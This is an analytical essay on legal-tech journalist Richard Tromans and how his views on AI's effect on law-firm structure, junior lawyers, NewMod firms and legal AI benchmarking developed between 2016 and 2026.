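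The second was a joint event with Chamelio on why companies still measure the value of legal AI badly. Chamelio's chief executive had written a guest article for the site in March. A legal tech company can thus reach much the same audience through an article, a video, a webinar and a conference stage, all hosted by Tromans, so he has many continuing relationships with the companies he reports on.

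### Speaking, consulting and smaller projects

Tromans spoke at other people's events well before he had his own. In September 2017 he gave an overview of legal AI at Nordic Legal Tech Day (Artificial Lawyer, *Growing Nordic Legal Tech Day Celebrates Legal AI*, 2017). By 2025 he had made the case for AI in law in places including Brazil, Berlin, Tokyo, Washington and Stockholm. He was booked to give the closing keynote by video at the Lawtech Summit on Australia's Gold Coast in September 2026.

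His consulting has become much less visible. In the site's first summer he gave his consultancy's email address, but he signs his posts from 2025 and 2026 only as founder of Artificial Lawyer and chair of Legal Innovators. He may still have consulting clients.

The other projects are small. The site's menu includes a guide to legal tech education. In February 2026 Tromans started The Robot Times, a publication about robotics, but it was dormant by June. That summer he ran a serial called *The Innovators*, whose third part left its characters facing a difficult press conference.

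## What Tromans has argued about AI in law, 2016 to 2026

Since 2016 Tromans has argued that AI will break the link between a law firm's profits and the number of junior lawyers it employs. He still thinks so, but he now expects the change to take much longer and has thought harder about what is holding it back.

Tromans's signed essays are the most reliable guide to his views. Artificial Lawyer also runs unsigned commentary in the voice of "AL" or "this site". He probably wrote this too, since he said in 2022 that he wrote everything except the contributed pieces.

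### The argument of 2016

His essay on "the industrialisation of cognition" starts from the RAVN demonstration that led to the site. Tromans estimated that the software processed 40 pages of leases at least 60 times faster than a paralegal would. He based the paralegal's speed on how long a fairly quick reader takes to read a page of a novel, and allowed extra time for dense legal text.

The comparison overstates the time saved because it leaves out the time someone spent teaching the software which phrases to look for and the time a lawyer would spend checking the results. If a paralegal had to reread all 40 pages to check them, the firm would save nothing. On checking, Tromans relied only on claims by RAVN and its clients that the software was more accurate than people. He had a better answer on teaching time, since the system can apply what it has learned to similar documents.

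Tromans argued that a firm can't charge by the hour for work that takes minutes. He expected firms to charge by the page or, more likely, to agree a fixed fee. Extra juniors would then add to a firm's costs instead of its profits. He thought leverage, the ratio of juniors to partners, might be at its peak, and that firms might even go back to one junior per partner.

Tromans hoped firms would invest heavily in AI and cut their fees for routine work. They could then handle more matters at once, so they would win more clients. They would need more senior people and fewer juniors, changing the shape of their staffing from a pyramid to a mushroom.

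In Tromans's "nightmare scenario", law firms do just enough with AI to look up to date, while their clients' in-house teams build their own systems or another provider, such as a Big Four accountancy firm, takes the work. He estimated that large commercial firms could lose between a quarter and a third of their revenue to in-house AI. They would protect partners' profits by letting fewer lawyers into the partnership and hiring cheaper staff, rather than making fuller use of AI.

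Tromans didn't explain how he got the figure of a quarter to a third, and he didn't say when either future would arrive. The forecasts are therefore hard to refute, but ten years on we can at least ask which way things have gone.

### What happened instead

Large firms have mostly prospered without changing their structure. Thomson Reuters' *Legal Industry Experiencing Tectonic Shift* (2026) puts profit per lawyer at the 100 top-earning US firms 53.7% higher than in 2019. Demand for the average firm's work grew by 2.5% in 2025. Spending on lawyers' pay rose by 8.2%, with increases at every level of seniority, and technology spending rose by 9.7%.

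Growing demand is hard to reconcile with in-house teams having taken a quarter of the work. The pay figures also suggest that firms still want juniors, but they don't show whether leverage has changed, because a firm could be paying more to fewer people. The number of juniors per partner would be a better test.

In the undated *Survey of Law Firm Attorneys*, 55% of respondents expected AI to let their firms handle more matters without adding staff, but only 26% said this had happened. Two-thirds had seen no effect on profits. These numbers come from a sales description of the survey, so they deserve only a little weight.

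Tromans gave a mixed picture of in-house teams in Artificial Lawyer's *ChatGPT is Three* (2025). He was meeting general counsel (the heads of in-house legal teams) who used many AI tools in their own work, but as a group they weren't demanding that their law firms work differently. He attributed this to culture, since in-house lawyers are "cut from the same cloth" as the lawyers they hire. This is his impression, but he meets a lot of enthusiasts at conferences, which if anything makes his report of slow change more believable.

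Tromans didn't dispute that law firms were doing well. The unsigned Artificial Lawyer article *As AI Arrives, Law Firms More Profitable Than Ever* (2026) congratulates firms on their profits and attributes them to selling the hours of large teams of juniors, with just enough technology to support them. That is close to how firms behave in his nightmare scenario, except that their clients haven't punished them for it.

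The article offers three explanations, which could all be true. The first is that deals were so plentiful, and clients so relaxed about cost, that little else mattered. The second is that firms were using AI for isolated tasks and hadn't rebuilt whole workflows around it. The third is that AI should raise profits anyway, because no business willingly pays for something that makes it earn less.

That last point is consistent with the "fundamental clash" between AI and the labour pyramid that Tromans says he has written about since 2016 only if the firm changes how it charges, or finds enough new work to fill the hours that AI frees. Small firms may find this easier. In May 2025 a LexisNexis survey found that 34% of small-firm lawyers expected generative AI to make their firm more profitable. Artificial Lawyer agreed with them in *AI Will Make My Firm More Profitable, Says Small Law* (2025),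 partly because many such firms do highly standardised work.

In the January 2026 article, Tromans also raises a "Last Days of Rome" possibility, in which profits peak just before a collapse. For that to happen, clients would have to push back hard and firms would have to face real competition from rivals that used AI differently. He saw little evidence of such pushback and no sign of such competition. Thomson Reuters, which sells technology to law firms, was more alarmed and warned that the forces behind the boom were also "undermining the ground beneath them".

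### NewMods and the wait until 2037

If that competition comes, Tromans expects it from the NewMods. Artificial Lawyer's *The New Model Army Has Arrived* (2025) introduced several of them. Pierson Ferdinand covers the full range of commercial work with no junior lawyers. Crosby uses AI and lawyers to review routine commercial contracts in under an hour, and Garfield handles small claims. He wrote that in each of them AI did most of the legal labour in place of a pyramid of associates.

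Ten months later he changed the definition. In Artificial Lawyer's *Why NewMod, Not AI-First?* (2026) he argued that using AI no longer set these firms apart, since large firms like Kirkland & Ellis used it too. He now distinguished them by their business model. A NewMod doesn't bill for time, aims to quote a fixed fee, tends to charge far less than a large firm and shares its efficiency gains with the client. In the US it often pairs a law firm with a connected technology company, because outside investors can fund the technology company.

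This definition is better because it explains why the same software can cause problems for one firm and benefit another. It is also harder to check, because Tromans gives no prices and a new firm's claim that it passes on its savings may be marketing.

NewMods were still tiny at the end of 2025. Artificial Lawyer estimated that their combined revenue was less than that of a single practice group at some global firms. Investors still expect them to grow, and in July 2026 Norm Ai raised $120 million at a valuation of $1.2 billion, according to Artificial Lawyer's *NewMods*. In November the traditional firm HSF Kramer hired six of Norm Ai's "legal engineers", so established firms can also respond by poaching NewMods' specialists.

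Tromans expects the whole global legal market to have changed by about 2037. He argues that lawyers who trained to work in a certain way will be around for a long time, and that an industry's rules and habits lag behind its tools, as roads and parking lagged behind the car. Some in the business expect much faster change. Cox (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, quotes James Sutton, founder of the AI-based firm Carta Law, who thinks such firms could make up to 75% of the legal market in three years and eventually all of it.

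Sutton is describing the triumph of his own kind of firm. Tromans also has a commercial interest in excitement about legal AI, and he campaigns for change, so his slower forecast goes somewhat against his interests. He may also have learned from experience. In 2017 he told Chisling that business as usual was ending because clients were "really pushing for change", but eight years later he was still waiting for them to do so.

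### If AI stopped making mistakes

Tromans has moved back and forth on jobs. He ended the 2016 essay by saying goodbye to paralegals: "So long, and thanks for all the reading." A year later he was much gentler. In remarks published on the blog of a company that sold legal AI, he told Chisling that AI was there to "augment legal labor" and would let lawyers be lawyers again by taking over some of the repetitive work. But in *If We Achieve Legal AI Perfection* (2025), a signed essay in Artificial Lawyer, he wondered whether the idea that AI must only ever support lawyers was just a way to avoid scaring off buyers.

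The 2025 essay also considers the time spent checking AI's work, which his 2016 argument left out. A lawyer who saves 30 minutes by using AI and then spends 30 minutes checking its work has gained nothing. Tromans put the accuracy of generative AI at about 80% on many legal tasks, and asked what would happen if it reached 99.9%.

Tromans's argument depends on seeing a law firm as "a pyramid of quality control" as well as a pyramid of labour. Senior lawyers correct the juniors' work, partners correct the senior lawyers' work, and the client may correct the partners' work. Such a firm can use software that makes mistakes without changing its business model, because it already employs people to find mistakes. If AI were nearly perfect, there would be little left for juniors to do or for anyone to check, and employing hundreds of juniors would become "a terrible loss-maker".

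Tromans was sceptical of the usual reassurance that juniors will move on to more complex work. He imagined a firm that takes on 100 matters a month and uses AI to halve the time each one needs. To keep everyone as busy as before, the firm would have to find another 100 matters a month, and he doubted that it would.

Recent court cases suggest that the quality control is less dependable than he assumed. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) reported that the elite Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a judge in April 2026 for a motion that contained AI hallucinations. Legal Futures' *AI will hallucinate* describes a 2025 case in which lawyers from Ellis George and K&L Gates filed a brief with made-up citations, and a court official ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. In both cases the errors got past everyone who should have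 caught them. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but imperfect AI may fit into law firms less well than Tromans thought.

Another, longer-term problem is that people learn to spot mistakes by doing the junior work that AI is taking over. Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) warns that firms could end up with lawyers who supervise AI but never developed the judgement to know when it is wrong. A firm with no juniors can hire experienced lawyers trained by other firms, but not every firm can do that. Tromans's essay doesn't deal with this problem.

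### Blame and judgement

Tromans doesn't believe that even near-perfect AI would bring "the end of lawyers". He argues that lawyers would still own the firms and look after the human side of the job and, above all, that clients would want someone to blame when things went wrong. He called lawyers "blame sponges" and wrote that the need for someone to carry the risk is "never going away".

Richard Susskind, who has written about technology and law for 45 years, is less reassuring. According to Rose's *Susskind* (2026), he expects generative AI to be reliable for most practical purposes by the early 2030s. He expects that most systems will need no human supervision by then, and that keeping a person involved will be more likely to make the results worse.

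Susskind thinks lawyers are confusing a process with its outcome when they reply, as they often do, that a machine can't exercise judgement. He argues that people use judgement to cope with uncertainty, so what matters is whether machines can cope with it too, by whatever means. He says they clearly can, because they draw on vast amounts of data, whereas a lawyer has only personal experience.

This doesn't address Tromans's main defence of lawyers, which is about responsibility. A client might accept that the software handles uncertainty better than any partner and still want a firm it can sue if the deal goes wrong. The weakness in Tromans's position is that the firm needn't be a law firm. A company selling legal AI could accept liability in its contracts and insure itself, and the client could then sue the same company that supplied the advice. That would fit Susskind's prediction that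 the legal businesses that thrive will be those that build the systems.

Susskind agrees with Tromans about the present, and also thinks that many elite firms, whatever they say in press releases, privately see AI as a way to make more money from the old pyramid. They are close on timing too, since Tromans thought 99.9% accuracy might come in about ten years. They differ most over the eventual outcome. Susskind expects people without legal training to handle their own legal affairs with AI, leaving limited scope for traditional lawyers, while Tromans expects law firms to look much the same from the outside but have far fewer juniors.

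### Who should test the software?

If so much depends on accuracy, somebody has to measure it. When Tromans returned in April 2024, he promised a "Middle Way" of being "alive to both the pros and cons" of AI while still pushing for change. Six weeks later, he had a chance to apply this approach to the Stanford study of the accuracy of legal research tools.

The early version of Stanford's study found that the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools each hallucinated more than 17% of the time, according to LawSites' *Stanford will augment its study finding that AI legal research tools hallucinate* (2024). The LexisNexis tool answered 65% of queries accurately, and the Thomson Reuters tool answered 18% accurately.

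*Problematic Stanford GenAI Study Takes Aim at Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis* (2024), an unsigned Artificial Lawyer article, objected that the researchers had tested the wrong Thomson Reuters product, one that searches the company's practical guides for lawyers rather than the Westlaw tool that searches case law. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker put one of the study's trick questions to the Westlaw tool, which identified the false assumption in it. The article also doubted whether trick questions were a fair test, since nobody knew how often lawyers ask questions with false premises. But it accepted several of the researchers' reasons why connecting a model to a legal database doesn't eliminate hallucination.

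The objection about the product was sound, but Lerner reported in Law360 Pulse that, according to the researchers, Thomson Reuters had refused them access to the Westlaw tool when they first asked. The published version of the study, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, 2025), includes the Westlaw tool and still gives hallucination rates of 17% to 33%.

Artificial Lawyer also ran a guest post on the study, *Beyond Accuracy to Understanding*, in which Orton (2024) argued that the dispute over accuracy was distracting people from the study's more useful lessons. Tromans did not necessarily share Orton's opinion, or those in much of the site's other commentary on testing. Artificial Lawyer's *GenAI Benchmarking* lists articles by the chief executives of LegalOn and The Contract Network alongside news reports of new tests.

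In *Why We Need Standards For Legal GenAI*, a signed article published in Artificial Lawyer in July 2024, Tromans compared buying legal AI to buying a car with no agreed figures for its safety, speed or fuel consumption. He wanted shared tests for each use of the software, so that an accuracy claim would mean the same thing from every vendor. Buyers could then do less testing of their own, and honest vendors could sell faster.

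Artificial Lawyer also supported a benchmarking project by Litig, a British group of legal technology specialists who mostly work for law firms. Litig (2024) reports that more than 40 organisations attended the first workshop that August, and that Tromans opened it with a talk on why the industry needed a benchmark.

In October 2025 he assessed a result more favorable to AI. The testing company Vals had put 200 legal research questions to ChatGPT, three specialist legal products and a group of lawyers who could use any resource except generative AI. Half the score was for accuracy, 40% for citing proper legal sources and 10% for being clear enough to share with a client. The AI systems beat the lawyers on all three criteria.

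*Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), an unsigned Artificial Lawyer article, welcomed the result but warned against reading too much into it. The lawyers tested apparently had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to ask them for more, and answering research questions is very different from arguing a case in court. ChatGPT did about as well as the specialist products, which the article argued should push their makers to offer something extra. It also suggested that clients who pay a lot for legal research should raise the matter with their law firms.

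This time he criticised the big vendors as well, at least one of which had taken part and then withheld its results. In line with his complaint about Stanford, he argued that tests are only really useful if they include the products most lawyers use. He also thought no single test was enough and called for "a basket of evals".

His 2024 essay on standards comes closest to discussing regulation. He described four ways the push for shared tests might turn out, from an informal exchange of information to a regulator that could penalise vendors, and thought the regulator "probably the least likely". This was a forecast about legal software, and he didn't say whether he would welcome a regulator. In December 2025 he wrote that AI would "alter everything human society does", but in the articles discussed here he takes no position on wider AI safety or on how governments should regulate AI in general.
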